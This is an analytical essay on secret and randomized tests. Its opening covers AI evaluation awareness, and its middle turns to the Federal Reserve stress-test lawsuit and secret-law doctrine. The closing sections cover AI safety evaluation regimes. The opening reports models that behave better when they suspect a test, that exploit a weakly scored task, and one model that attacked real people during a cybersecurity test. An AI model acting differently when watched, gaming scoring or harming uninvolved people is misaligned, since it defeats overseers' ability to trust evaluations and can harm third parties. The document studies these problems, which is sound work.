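Even if a model considers the possibility that it is being tested in 96% of tests, it may not be able to tell tests from real work. That also depends on how often it considers the possibility in ordinary tasks. If it does so in 90% of them, its suspicion barely helps distinguish the two. If it does so in only 5%, suspicion is 19 times as common in tests and distinguishes them very well. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) therefore examined both how readily a model raises the question and how well it can tell the difference in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, an earlier AISI report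 on four models that worked as research assistants in a simulated AI company.

Anthropic, which makes Claude, measures something closer to an effect on behavior. Its system card for Mythos 5.2, a document on the model's abilities and risks, describes an investigator that reads the model's internal activity and a judge that scores each test conversation from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this was connected to a concrete choice it made. cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that 43% of conversations with Mythos 5.2 reached that score, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier Claude models. The 43% figure is consistent with AISI's 96%, because a model can wonder about a test without doing anything differently.

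cheema's complaint is that Anthropic gave almost no estimate of how the choices changed, in either direction or size. That seems a fair criticism. A model that becomes more careful in 43% of tests and one that becomes more reckless in 43% of tests would get the same score. Anthropic does acknowledge that test recognition lowers its confidence in its safety results, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, had already listed as a limitation that it may be more common than the company believes.

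### What suspicion says about behavior

A simple formula shows how much could be at stake. If a model suspects a test in a share *s* of cases, misbehaves at rate *a* when it does and at rate *b* when it doesn't, then

*Overall rate = s × a + (1 − s) × b.*

Suppose a model misbehaves 2% of the time when it suspects a test and 10% of the time when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 96% of test cases, the tester will measure a misbehavior rate of 2.3%. If it suspects a test in only 10% of real tasks, the rate in use will be 9.2%, about four times as high. If the two misbehavior rates were equal, suspicion would make no difference. Anthropic aims for this, and in its published principles it asks Claude to behave the same way whether or not it thinks someone is testing it.

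Several experiments have found that AI models behave differently when they suspect a test. In a 2025 experiment on OpenAI models, summarized in *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights September 25*, researchers edited the models' written reasoning. Removing remarks about being in a test raised the rate of covert rule-breaking from 13.2% to 24.2%, and adding such remarks lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%. Training meant to reduce this behavior had also made the models mention tests more often, so part of the apparent improvement may have come from suspicion of being tested. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes a similar result for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which weakening internal signals linked to fake or suspicious content led to fewer mentions of tests and more misbehavior.

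A small experiment from November 2026 suggests that the newest models may react more strongly to being told they are in a test. It used Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with extra safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes an exercise with a tempting shortcut, run with and without a line saying that the exercise was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the rates were 57% and 53%.

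The size of the drop may not hold up elsewhere, because the result comes from a couple of days' work on one exercise with one added line, which peralice picked as the most "telling" change from an earlier set of tests. In another of peralice's checks, Fable 5.2 took shortcuts in only about 10% of runs across a larger set of exercises built to tempt it, compared with about 30% for another recent Claude model. Yet Fable 5.2 exploited the scoring method of an ordinary programming task that happened to be weakly scored. A model can look more honest on tests that are obviously about honesty than on a test of something else.

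OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found the opposite kind of error in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*. They compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real work, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference. Its success rate rose substantially when it was told what the test was for and fell substantially when it was told the wrong purpose. The gap between tests and real work was largest for the models that most often misidentified the purpose. For example, a model that mistakes a safety test for a test of persistence may continue past a warning that would have stopped it in real use.

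This may also explain why adding one line about measuring agent behavior changed Fable 5.2's behavior so much, since that line nearly reveals the test's purpose. If so, hiding a test's purpose matters more than hiding the test itself. But hiding the purpose also has a drawback, because a model that misidentifies it will look less safe than it is.

The two kinds of error make a good result hard to interpret. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI both found that newer models behaved better than the older Mythos 5, but disagreed on whether better training or test recognition was responsible. The test results alone can't settle the question, because either would produce the same good behavior.

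Bad behavior is easier to interpret, even when a model suspects a test. During an AISI cybersecurity test in July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who were not involved. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model frequently reasoned that its targets were simulated, on grounds that didn't hold up. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers advise testers to count misbehavior as important evidence even if the model reasons that nothing is real. A model that mistakes a real situation for a test can still do harm.

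One way to reduce suspicion is to build tests from real conversations. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment*, an OpenAI paper, takes recent conversations between users and an existing model, removes identifying details and has the new model continue them. The questions are new each time and contain fewer of the artificial details that reveal a test. The method is weaker for rare and dangerous situations, which may rarely appear in ordinary conversations. It is also hard for anyone but the developer to use. OpenAI acknowledged in a post the same day that outside evaluators generally can't get such conversations because they are private.

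## Is a secret test lawful and fair?

A court could force a regulator to reveal a hidden model long before firms work it out. No court has done this to the Fed, and the one lawsuit seeking this is ending without a ruling.

### The banks' lawsuit

On December 24, 2024, the day after the Board promised to propose disclosing its models, five business groups sued it in federal district court in Columbus, Ohio. They were the Bank Policy Institute, the American Bankers Association, the US Chamber of Commerce, the Ohio Chamber of Commerce and the Ohio Bankers League. In Bank Policy Institute's *Complaint* (2024), the groups said they supported stress tests and even the use of the results to set capital requirements. They asked the court to stop the Board from using its models and scenarios to set those requirements from 2026 onward unless it first sought public comment on them and then published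 the final versions.

The groups admitted that the Board's promise might address some or all of their concerns. They sued anyway because the deadline for challenging some of the policies behind the test was February 2025.

They relied on the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the 1946 law that governs how US federal agencies make rules, and on the constitutional right to due process. They made seven claims:

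- The Board should have asked for public comment on the scenarios and on the models (two claims).
- It should have published the models, because the APA bars unpublished rules and because the Constitution requires fair notice (two claims).
- Its policies of 2019 and 2020, which set up the test in its later form, were arbitrary because it had brushed aside requests for more openness (three claims).

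The claims about publication and fair notice cover only the models, because the Board already published the scenarios. If a regulator published its models without inviting comment, it would defeat those two claims but not the claim about public comment.

The groups asked for a judgment in March 2025. In May, before written arguments were due to finish, the groups and the Fed jointly asked the court to pause the case. The groups said the Fed was making a good-faith effort to comply with the law, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Fed, plaintiffs seek pause in stress test lawsuit* (2025). The court extended the pause in July, and the parties asked for another extension in October.

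The Chinese financial news site 中财网 reported on December 5, 2026, that the groups had decided to withdraw the suit. According to its article *美联储压力测试透明度提升 银行资本规划空间扩大* (2026), the groups credit the Fed with disclosing its equations and coefficients before the test and with averaging results over two years. A withdrawn suit sets no precedent, so the banks would have to argue the case from the beginning if a future Board wanted to hide its models again. The Board would first have to repeal its disclosure rule through notice and comment.

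The Fed gave its reasons for secrecy in the notices that the groups were challenging. In 2017 it said that disclosing more about its models had "significant public benefits", but it rejected full disclosure for much the same reasons Tarullo gave. In 2020 it added that public comment on scenarios could encourage window dressing and make it harder to respond to new risks. These are policy reasons for secrecy and don't explain why the law would allow it.

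By the time of the lawsuit, the Fed was no longer defending secrecy very hard. The Bank Policy Institute's *Plaintiffs' Motion For Summary Judgment* (2025) quotes Jerome Powell, then the Fed's chair, telling Congress in February 2025 that the Supreme Court had increased the Fed's obligation to be transparent under the APA. The plaintiffs took this as an admission that the old test was legally untenable. That goes a little too far, because an agency that thinks a practice is lawful may still change it to avoid the risk of losing in court.

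### Notice and comment

When a federal agency makes a rule with the force of law, the APA generally requires it to publish a proposal, invite comments, answer the significant ones and explain the final rule. The banks argued that a stress test model is such a rule because it determines how much capital they must hold.

Two older decisions by the federal appeals court in Washington support them. In *McLouth Steel v. Thomas* (1988), the Environmental Protection Agency used a model to predict the levels of hazardous substances in a steel company's waste, and refused to exempt the waste from regulation. The agency called the model one of many tools, but the court found that the agency treated it as binding in most cases and should have taken public comment. In *Batterton v. Marshall* (1980), the same court applied the public comment requirement to a statistical method for estimating unemployment,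 because the estimates helped decide how much job funding local governments received.

The Ohio court is in the Sixth Circuit, so it had to follow that circuit's precedent rather than either decision. In 2018, the Sixth Circuit required notice and comment for a change in how the government calculated a limit on certain Medicaid payments to hospitals.

The Fed's best reply would probably have been that it had already taken public comment on the buffer formula in its 2020 rulemaking and was now applying that formula to one bank at a time. Agencies can decide individual cases without consulting the public. But the Fed applied the same equations to every large bank, which looks much more like a rule than 32 separate decisions.

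The APA also has a "good cause" exception for cases where notice and comment would be against the public interest. Courts have accepted it for price freezes, since companies that knew a freeze was coming would raise their prices first. This is a legal version of the gaming argument, but it justifies only a short period of secrecy. The government publishes a price freeze when it takes effect, whereas the Fed kept its models mostly hidden for more than a decade.

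Public comment doesn't guarantee fairness to everyone. According to a count cited in the complaint, more than 97% of 356 comments on a 2023 proposal for stricter capital rules opposed it or raised substantial concerns. The banks present this as evidence that public comment exposes bad rules. It could also mean that most people who comment expect stricter rules to cost them money, though the critics included academics and civil rights groups.

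Campbell (2026), in *Lawsuit accuses Bowman, Fed of 'rigging' comment process*, reports that the advocacy group Better Markets sued the Fed in September, alleging that Bowman had coached bankers in secret meetings on how to comment on proposed capital rules. The allegation is unproven and isn't about the stress test models. But if regulators do coach some commenters in private, public comment gives everyone else much less influence than it seems to.

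### Fair notice of what a firm must do

The Constitution's guarantee of due process requires the government to tell people what the law demands before punishing them for failing to do it. In *United States v. Chrysler* (1998), a court applied this rule to a regulator's test. The government had ordered Chrysler to recall cars that failed a test of their seat belt anchors. The result depended on where the tester placed a block that stood in for a passenger's hips. The court refused to enforce the recall because the published standard hadn't made the required position clear.

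The banks had a weaker case than Chrysler because each bank knew its new buffer before it had to comply. The Fed told each bank the number by June 30, and the buffer took effect on October 1. In those three months a bank could cut its dividend or issue shares, but it could not undo years of lending. When it made those loans, it could not know how much capital they would later require.

The banks' best example is operational risk, such as fraud and lawsuits, which accounted for 22% of all projected losses in the 2024 test. According to the complaint, the Board published only the total for all banks and didn't tell any bank its own figure. A bank with $6.0 billion of projected losses and an average share of operational losses would be unable to examine about $1.3 billion of them, even after the test.

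### Unpublished rules and the exemptions for secrets

The APA separately requires agencies to publish general rules in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. An agency can't enforce an unpublished rule, which courts call "secret law", against people who had no actual notice of it. The claim that the Fed violated this requirement depends on much the same question as the claim about public comment. If the model is a rule that applies to a whole class of banks, the Fed had to publish it.

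The Freedom of Information Act, which is now part of the APA, lets agencies withhold several kinds of documents. One exemption covers law enforcement techniques, as well as guidelines whose disclosure could help people break the law. Another, which courts have interpreted broadly, covers material related to the examination of banks, such as a supervisor's report on whether a particular bank manages its risks well.

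The Fed could have argued that its models are exempt from disclosure under the Freedom of Information Act because they relate to bank examinations. That might have answered the claim about unpublished rules, but not the claims about notice and comment or due process, because the Act's exemptions don't apply to those requirements. The Supreme Court has also made it harder to justify secrecy with a general argument about gaming. For thirty years some courts let agencies withhold internal rules whenever disclosure might help people evade the law, but the Court rejected that reading of the Act in *Milner v. Department of the Navy* (2011).

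### Hidden audits and hidden standards

Tax authorities tell taxpayers far less about when they will be audited than the Fed told banks about when they would be tested, yet few people object. The US Internal Revenue Service hides the formula it uses to choose tax returns for audit, and Congress has protected that secrecy by statute since 1981. If the formula flagged deductions above 10% of income and the agency published it, some people would claim 9.9% to avoid an audit.

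Taxpayers who want to obey the law don't need the audit formula. If they owe $20,000, they owe it whether or not anyone checks, and they can work out the amount from published rules. A secret tax rate would be different, because even an honest taxpayer couldn't know how much to pay.

It is harder to judge whether a hidden scoring model is lawful and fair. A town might tax houses at 1% of their market value but hide the formula it uses to estimate that value. If the formula values a family's $400,000 house at $500,000, their bill is $5,000 instead of $4,000. The town has a reason for secrecy, because owners who knew the formula could alter their houses to lower the tax. When England taxed houses by the number of windows, owners bricked some of them up. The family can still contest the bill without seeing the formula by showing what similar houses have sold for.

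A bank in the same position has nothing comparable to show. It knows the published goal of having enough capital to survive a severe recession, but nobody can observe what its loans would lose in a recession that never happens, so it can only offer its own estimate against the Fed's. A hidden stress test model is therefore closer to a hidden tax rate than the town's formula is.

| What the regulator hides | Can a careful firm still tell what the law requires? | Position in US law |
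|---|---|---|
| Who faces an audit or inspection, and when | Yes | Widely accepted, sometimes protected by statute |
| A formula for estimating something that people can observe | Mostly, if it can appeal with evidence of its own | Depends on whether the formula is itself a rule |
| A formula for estimating something that nobody can observe | Only roughly | Disputed, and no court has ruled on the stress test |
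| The standard itself | No | Generally unlawful |

A randomized test avoids most of these problems, because the regulator can take comment on the whole pool of scenarios and their odds before the draw. In their letter on the 2026 scenarios, summarized in SIFMA's *Proposed 2026 Stress Test Scenarios Improve Transparency*, the associations complained that the new framework still gives the Fed "inordinate discretion" over each year's choices. A draw would remove much of that discretion. A court might still call the test arbitrary if two similar banks got different requirements by chance, so the Fed would be safer drawing one scenario for all the banks.

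### Rules for the public and rules for officials

Some legal theorists have defended a limited kind of secret law. In *Decision Rules and Conduct Rules*, Meir Dan-Cohen (1984) distinguishes conduct rules, which govern how the public should behave, from decision rules, which govern how officials should judge that behavior. He imagines a world with "acoustic separation", in which the public hears only the conduct rules and officials hear only the decision rules.

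One of his examples is duress, the defense that someone committed a crime under threat. If people know that courts will excuse them, they may give in to threats too easily. But it would be unfair to punish someone who gave in to a terrible threat. With acoustic separation, lawmakers could tell the public never to commit the crime and tell judges to be lenient.

The Fed's old test roughly fits this scheme. The conduct rule required banks to hold enough capital to keep lending through a severe recession, and the Fed's staff used the models to judge whether they did. But the test differs from the duress example in fairness. The hidden rule on duress can only help the defendant, who gets a milder result than the public rule threatened, whereas a hidden model can force a bank to hold $1 billion more than it could reasonably have expected.

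Separation also works only if people don't learn the decision rules. As banks that can afford analysts work out the Fed's equations from their test results, the decision rule becomes a conduct rule for those banks only.

### Is gaming a good enough reason for secrecy?

In *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, Ignacio Cofone and Katherine Strandburg (2019) argue that organizations often cite the risk of gaming to justify secrecy when that risk is small. They ask how closely the measures an algorithm uses track what the decision-maker cares about, how easily people can change those measures, and whether the changes would lead to wrong decisions.

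If a lender's algorithm rewards people who pay their bills on time, borrowers who learn this may start paying on time. That makes them better borrowers, so the lender loses nothing by telling them. But if the algorithm rewards people for having three bank accounts, borrowers can easily open more accounts without becoming more likely to repay. Disclosing that rule would do harm, though the lender would do better to find another measure than to keep this one secret.

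The banks had made a similar argument to the Fed. The Clearing House, a predecessor of the Bank Policy Institute, wrote in 2018 that adapting to a regulation "is not 'gaming' or 'reverse engineering'; it is obedience and compliance." That argument holds only where the model is accurate. The bank in the opening example obeyed every rule, but its losses in a deep recession rose by $300 million.

The Clearing House had better answers, though. It said banks can't quickly sell and buy back large portfolios of loans, that supervisors could spot attempts to do so, and that the right response to an error in a model is to correct it. Barr's example of the macro hedges partly supports the second point, since supervisors did eventually deal with them. The complaint adds that regulators published detailed formulas in their 2023 capital proposal without worrying about gaming. This argument is less persuasive,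 because banks can already choose riskier loans within a published risk weight, and the stress test is supposed to catch some of that risk.

The best defense of secrecy is to accept Cofone and Strandburg's questions and answer them for large banks. As Tarullo pointed out, the model only estimates the losses that the Fed cares about. A bank can change its score far more easily than most borrowers can change theirs, in some cases by buying a three-month contract. If the score is wrong, taxpayers may bear part of the loss, though they had no say in the bank's choice. A large bank also deserves less sympathy than someone denied a loan for an unknown reason, because the bank has expert staff and profits from a business that the government protects.

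Leitner and Williams show that a secret test beats full disclosure if the regulator can freely adjust the threshold, which strengthens this defense. But their result supports hiding only the parts of a model that banks could exploit. A bank can't change its history of fraud and lawsuits the way it can change its loans, so it seems that disclosing the operational risk model would have done the least harm. According to the banks, that model was also one of the most secret parts of the test.

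### Safeguards that keep the surprise

The simplest way for a regulator to make a secret test fairer is to publish it afterward, as exam boards do with old papers. Firms and academics could then find errors and check that the regulator treated everyone alike. But next year's test stays secret only if it differs from this year's. The Fed's equations changed little from year to year, so publishing the old ones would have revealed most of the new ones.

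The regulator can also let independent experts examine the model in confidence. The Fed's Model Validation Group was independent of the people who built the models but not of the Fed. An outside panel could see the equations and the loan records of several banks, then publish its findings without the equations. Banks could nominate some of the members so that they don't have to trust a panel chosen by the Fed alone. The regulator would also have to bar members from working at banks until it replaces the model, because their knowledge would be very valuable to an employer.

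A right to reconsideration is more useful to a firm that thinks its own result is wrong. Banks have had one since 2020, but the Fed first granted a request in August 2024, when it lowered Goldman Sachs's buffer, according to The Spokesman-Review. The complaint raises the question of how a bank can appeal effectively without knowing the standards. The regulator could tell the bank, in confidence, which loans drove the bank's result and what data the regulator used. Each explanation reveals a little of the model, so the regulator should offer detailed ones only to firms that appeal. Someone other than the model's designers should decide the appeal.

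None of these safeguards would satisfy the APA if a court decided the model was a rule, because a confidential review is not public comment. Congress would then have to authorize the secrecy, as it did for tax audits and could do for tests of AI models.

### How a sealed commitment works

A regulator that publishes its test afterward could have changed the rules after seeing the results. *Accountable Algorithms*, by Joshua Kroll, Joanna Huey, Solon Barocas and colleagues (2017), describes how a cryptographic commitment can rule this out. The commitment works like a sealed envelope that the regulator hands over before the test and opens later.

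1. Before firms act, the regulator writes its scoring rules in a computer file and adds a long random number.
2. It runs the file through a hash function, a public formula that turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. The string works like a fingerprint, because changing a single digit in the file gives a completely different one.
3. It publishes the fingerprint and keeps the file secret.
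4. Firms act, and the regulator scores them using the rules in the file.
5. It publishes the file, including the random number. Anyone can run the file through the same function and check that the fingerprint matches.

The random number stops firms from working out the secret by checking guesses against the published fingerprint. Suppose the only secret is which of five published models the regulator will use. Without the random number, a bank could compute the fingerprints of all five and see which one matched.

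The regulator can't cheat by preparing two files with the same fingerprint, because finding such a pair for SHA-256, a widely used hash function, would take about 2¹²⁸ attempts. A computer making a billion billion attempts a second would need roughly ten trillion years.

The same method can show that a random draw was not rigged, even when the result has to stay secret for months. Suppose an inspector wants to visit a chemical plant on a random day of the year. In December, the inspector picks a secret number, called a seed, and publishes its fingerprint. On January 1, a public lottery produces another number. If the seed is 4,817 and the lottery number is 2,306, their sum is 7,123, which leaves a remainder of 188 when divided by 365. The inspector therefore visits on the 188th day, July 7. At the end of the year the inspector reveals the seed, and the plant's operator can repeat the calculation.

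The plant can't predict the date because it doesn't know the seed, and the inspector can't choose it because the lottery number comes after the commitment. A real system would use much longer numbers and combine the seed, the lottery number and the plant's name with a hash function. Otherwise the first plant visited could work out the dates for all the others.

The regulator could still refuse to reveal what it committed to if the contents were embarrassing, so the law should cancel any penalty based on a commitment that the regulator doesn't reveal. The random draw may also contain a mistake. The US government had to cancel the results of its 2011 diversity visa lottery because a programming error had favored people who applied in the first two days. A commitment wouldn't have prevented that error, but outsiders might have found it sooner if the government had published the program.

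Opening the envelope also reveals the model, which is a problem if the regulator wants to reuse it. Kroll and colleagues suggest a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical method for proving that a statement is true without revealing why. The regulator could use one to prove that each bank's score came from the sealed model while keeping the model secret. This would show that the regulator applied the same rules to every bank, but not that the rules were good. The proof would still be valid if the model projected a 3% loss on loans that would really lose 9%.

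## What secret or random tests would mean for AI developers

Evaluators already keep many of their questions for AI models secret, but outside China few governments have said what happens to a model that fails. The best-documented hidden test comes from MLCommons, a nonprofit that brings together AI companies and academics. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes the test, which sends a chatbot thousands of prompts designed to draw out harmful answers in 12 categories, including violent crime, self-harm and indiscriminate weapons.

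MLCommons publishes its rules for what counts as a harmful answer. According to its *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, developers can also see 12,000 practice prompts in each language, while another 12,000 stay hidden for the official test. MLCommons balanced the two sets so that a chatbot should score about the same on both. It also keeps secret the group of AI models that grades the answers, but according to *Technical Users*, developers can take an online practice test graded by the same models.

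A chatbot's grade depends on how it compares with a reference system. If the reference system gives harmful answers to 2% of prompts, a chatbot earns "Good" for a rate between 1% and 3%, "Fair" for a rate above 3% and up to 6%, and "Poor" for anything higher. "Excellent" requires a rate below 0.1%, which means fewer than 12 harmful answers to 12,000 prompts.

A developer can see its chatbot's overall grade and its grade in each category, but not which prompts it failed. If the official grade is very different from the practice one, MLCommons will look into it with the developer. This is a weak form of appeal, but a bad grade has no legal effect and only hurts the developer's reputation and perhaps drives away some customers. The test also doesn't measure usefulness, so a chatbot that refused to answer anything would get the top grade.

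The official test sends all 12,000 hidden prompts to the chatbot, which often runs on the developer's own computers. Ordinary abuse filters would block that many harmful messages, so evaluators use special channels arranged with each developer, as MLCommons' *Continuous Prompt Stewardship* (2026) explains. But these channels also let the developer identify which messages belong to the test. A dishonest developer could save them or, like Volkswagen, make its product respond differently to them. MLCommons asks developers not to record the prompts, and it has a reserve set to replace those that no longer distinguish safe models from unsafe ones.

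Google DeepMind has tried a stronger protection. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a trial with MLCommons, Singapore's AI Safety Institute and two other groups. The trial ran a Gemini Flash Lite model and the evaluators' prompts inside a sealed computing environment, so that the evaluators can't copy the model and Google can't read the prompts. The environment produces cryptographic evidence that both stay private. But it runs on Google's own cloud, so evaluators still have to trust that it keeps Google out. It also doesn't stop the model from recognizing a test.

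### Tests by the British and American governments

The UK AI Security Institute tests new models before their release, with the developers' agreement. It publishes some findings but keeps the details of its methods confidential so that nobody can manipulate the tests. It isn't a regulator, so a developer whose model gets a bad result can choose whether to add safeguards or release the model anyway.

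Leading US developers have a similar arrangement with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department. According to *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, the center's tests focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The test questions are secret, and the administration also did not disclose the terms of the agreements or what it would do if a model did badly.

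Developers get some public credit for letting outsiders test their models. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because the company works with a range of outside testers.

The US government has also shown that it can take a model off the market without any published test. In June 2026 it imposed export controls on two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic cut off access for all users. The administration gave no public explanation, as a Cato Institute commentary pointed out. Neil Chilson and Adam Thierer, two policy analysts quoted in R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of 'ad hoc' AI regulation*, warned that such unexplained actions would make companies "slow-walk new models". Those companies would be acting like the cautious bank that stops making good loans because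 it can't tell what the regulator will penalize. The analysts had no measurements to support their prediction.

### China's public exam and its secret one

China's 2023 rules require companies to register any public-facing model that could influence public opinion and to pass a security assessment before release, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

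Part of the assessment is public and is detailed in a national standard, State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). The company writes at least 2,000 questions on 31 risks, from inciting subversion of the state to disclosing trade secrets, and updates them at least once a month. It draws at least 1,000 of them at random, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The company also writes two sets of at least 500 questions each, one that the model should refuse to answer and one that it should answer, on topics such as Chinese history and customs. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second.

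The limit on refusals is a good idea that AILuminate lacks, because it stops a developer from passing with a useless chatbot. But a company that wrote the questions already knows what a random draw could include, just as a bank in the European stress test already knows the model, which is its own. The standard suggests optimizing a model with a set of risky questions and then testing it again. If a company used the same questions for both, it would be training the model on the test. MLCommons advises developers against training on its practice prompts for this reason.

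The standard is formally a recommendation, but *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (2026) describes it as the benchmark that companies must meet in practice to register a large model. Companies have responded by preparing for the published test, and TelecomLive's *How specialised agencies are helping AI companies*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that a small industry of agencies now coaches them for it.

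Officials also run their own secret tests. Bit Wise, a pseudonymous analyst who interviewed Chinese lawyers in 2024, describes the procedure in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*. A company gives the internet regulator accounts for testing its model before release. The regulator doesn't say what it tests, although everyone interviewed agreed that the content of answers mattered most. A company that doesn't pass adjusts its model and tries again, sometimes for many rounds. The government publishes only successful registrations, so nobody outside knows how many models are stuck in testing.

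Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2* quotes a Financial Times interview with an employee of a Hangzhou company whose model was tested. The company failed the first time for a reason that "wasn't very clear", asked its peers for advice, and passed the second time after "a bit of guessing and adjusting". It learned how to satisfy the examiner, but could easily have done so without understanding what had been wrong with its model.

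### What the law requires in Europe and the United States

Elsewhere the law mostly sets what developers must test for and report, not a score that a model must reach. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI has a chapter on the most capable models. Developers that sign it agree to test for risks such as biological weapons and loss of control, and normally to bring in independent evaluators. Each developer decides in advance how much risk it will accept and reports its results to the EU's AI Office. Most of the details stay confidential.

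The code sets no common questions or passing threshold. If a model fails its developer's own criteria, the developer must reduce the risk before going ahead. Under the AI Act, the law behind the code, the European Commission can also conduct its own evaluation of a model, order the developer to restrict or withdraw it, and fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

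California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act rely on disclosure. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* notes that both states already require large developers to publish a safety framework and a summary of their tests. Neither state runs the tests or sets a passing threshold, and developers can keep their test questions secret. A bad result isn't a violation in itself, but a developer breaks the law if it fails to report, makes false statements or ignores its own framework, so a vague framework is safer for it than a demanding one. Fines are up to $1 million per violation in California and up to $3 million for repeated violations in New York.

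Under the FRONTIER Act, a bill now before Congress, licensed private evaluators would assess the largest developers, and the Secretary of Commerce could issue an emergency order to suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to a summary by BillTrack50.

Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which Politico published on October 16, 2026. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes when the draft would let the government block a model. The risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and involve more than $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. It would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would then have to persuade a federal court.

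Evaluators would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours, but their finding alone would not block the model. As Hashim (2026) explains in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Commerce would have to make a separate case to a court, which would decide it "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators. The court would have to consider the harm a block would do to the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, objects that the draft doesn't tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

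This would make a secret test much less useful to the government. A judge who owes the evaluators no deference will want to know what they asked and how the model answered, and the developer's lawyers will want to check both. The court could examine the questions in private, but the government couldn't win by producing a score and refusing to explain it. This helps give developers fair notice but slows the process, which matters a great deal if the risk is imminent. Anthropic has said it will revise the part of the draft that overrides state laws.

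### Who should hold the questions?

The main argument for hidden questions is that published ones become less useful over time. MLCommons cites a review that scored 26 AI benchmarks from 0 to 100 on how long they stay useful. The median was 5. AILuminate scored 75, which MLCommons attributes partly to the benchmark's private prompts. Google DeepMind's team makes the same argument for hidden questions.

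MLCommons also says developers have little or no long-term incentive to cheat, even though it keeps 12,000 prompts secret. Its claim may be nearly right while the only reward is a good grade on a website. But if a law made the grade a condition of release, developers would have far more reason to cheat.

MLCommons wants to keep its method open "even when the prompts themselves must remain private", with public criteria for choosing and retiring questions and a record of who wrote each one. This lets outsiders check a good deal, but not whether a particular hidden question is unfair or whether the grading program misread an answer. MLCommons admits the program sometimes makes mistakes.

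Hidden questions raise another problem when developers choose their own evaluators. Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators could certify themselves and take payment from the developer, as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. Hashim quotes Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, who expects evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least troublesome audits. Secrecy would make this worse, because the public couldn't see that one evaluator's test was easier than another's.

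The FRONTIER Act would deal with this by licensing evaluators. Fathom, a group that supports the bill, likes that it sets one public standard without writing a test method into law. Competing evaluators could improve their methods, and the government could revoke the license of any that did poor work. Industry critics in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* object to the "aggressive auditing regime" and to the data developers would have to share.

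All of this assumes good tests exist. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that they don't yet, at least for the severe risks covered by OpenAI's proposed federal plan. If that is right, governments should be wary of wholly secret tests for now, because secrecy would keep outsiders from helping improve the methods.

### Four ways to design the test

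A regulator that makes release depend on a test could choose among at least four designs. The table compares how well each deters gaming, whether a developer can tell what the law requires (fair notice), and whether the developer can predict its result.

| Design | Deterring gaming | Fair notice | Predictability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wholly secret test | Good at first, weaker with every attempt | Poor | Poor |
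| Published standard with held-out items | Good while the items stay hidden | Good on the standard, limited on individual items | Good if practice items resemble the hidden ones |
| Random draw from a published pool | Poor if developers can train on the whole pool | Very good | Good with a large draw |
| Published test plus unscored surprise tests | Poor directly, but good at exposing gaming | Very good | Very good |

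The Chinese regulator's own tests come closest to the wholly secret design. Their best feature is that a developer can't tailor its chatbot to a narrow set of questions, but it may instead make the chatbot refuse anything that might cause trouble. Euronews (2024) reports that China's most popular chatbots already decline questions about the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. The Chinese regulator presumably wants those refusals. A regulator concerned with chemical weapons wouldn't want a model to refuse to help chemistry students, so it would at least need to publish a limit on refusals.

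A random draw from a published pool works much less well for AI models than for learner drivers. A learner who practices all twenty maneuvers on the examiner's list can drive, but a developer can cheaply train a model on all 12,000 questions in a pool, and the model may learn the answers without becoming safer in other situations. Suppose this training cuts the model's failure rate to 1% on published questions but leaves it at 5% on unpublished ones. If the limit is 3%, the model will pass a test of 200 questions from the published pool more than 99% of the time, but a test of 200 unpublished questions only about 12% of the time.

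A regulator can partly solve this by publishing a program that generates new questions instead of publishing a fixed list. The program might vary the setting, the user's stated purpose and the way a harmful request is split into innocent-looking parts. Training a model on everything the program could generate would be closer to teaching it the skill being tested. But the questions will probably have a recognizable style, and developers will find the kinds of questions the program never generates.

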